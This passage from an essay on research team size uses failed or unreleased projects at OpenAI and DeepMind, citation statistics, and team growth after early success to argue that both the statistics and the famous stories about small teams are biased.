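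OpenAI and DeepMind had failures of this kind. One was Universe, OpenAI's attempt at a general agent that would look at the screen and work a virtual keyboard and mouse as a person does. When OpenAI released it in December 2016, the whole company had only a few dozen employees. The group behind it was small, talented and free to choose an ambitious goal, like the groups that succeeded later, but John Schulman now thinks the project came a decade too early. OpenAI had not yet trained the large language models that would later give such an agent some knowledge of the world to start with.

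DeepMind first put about half a dozen people on protein folding, and they had no success with the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo. OpenAI's volunteers gave up on their meeting bot before they settled on a general chat program. The paper on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow has 34 authors, the same number as the AlphaFold 2 paper. Sparrow worked reasonably well as research but was never released to the public, so team size can't explain why AlphaFold 2 became famous and Sparrow did not.

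Even this list is incomplete. OpenAI announced Universe, so outsiders know it failed, but laboratories seldom announce the projects they drop after a few months. To estimate the odds for teams of different sizes, a researcher would need a list of every project a laboratory started, along with each project's team size and outcome.

The statistical studies have a milder version of the same problem, because they leave out papers that nobody has cited. By Huang and Xie's count, this excludes 39.0% of papers with one author but only 14.5% of those with ten or more. In the 2019 result, 8.6% of cited single-author papers and 1.4% of cited ten-author papers were highly disruptive. Counting the uncited papers lowers those rates to about 5.2% and 1.2%, which reduces the single authors' advantage from about six times to a little over four. This correction is approximate, because the two sets of percentages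 come from different databases and some uncited items may be editorials.

Success can also change the size of a team. DeepMind enlarged the protein group after its early results looked promising, and OpenAI kept adding people to o1 as the idea proved successful. If laboratories add people to projects that are going well, successful papers will have long author lists even when the late arrivals contributed little, and abandoned projects will look small because they ended before more people joined. This would make large teams look better in the statistics than they are. Stories about famous small teams, however, are biased in favor of small teams.
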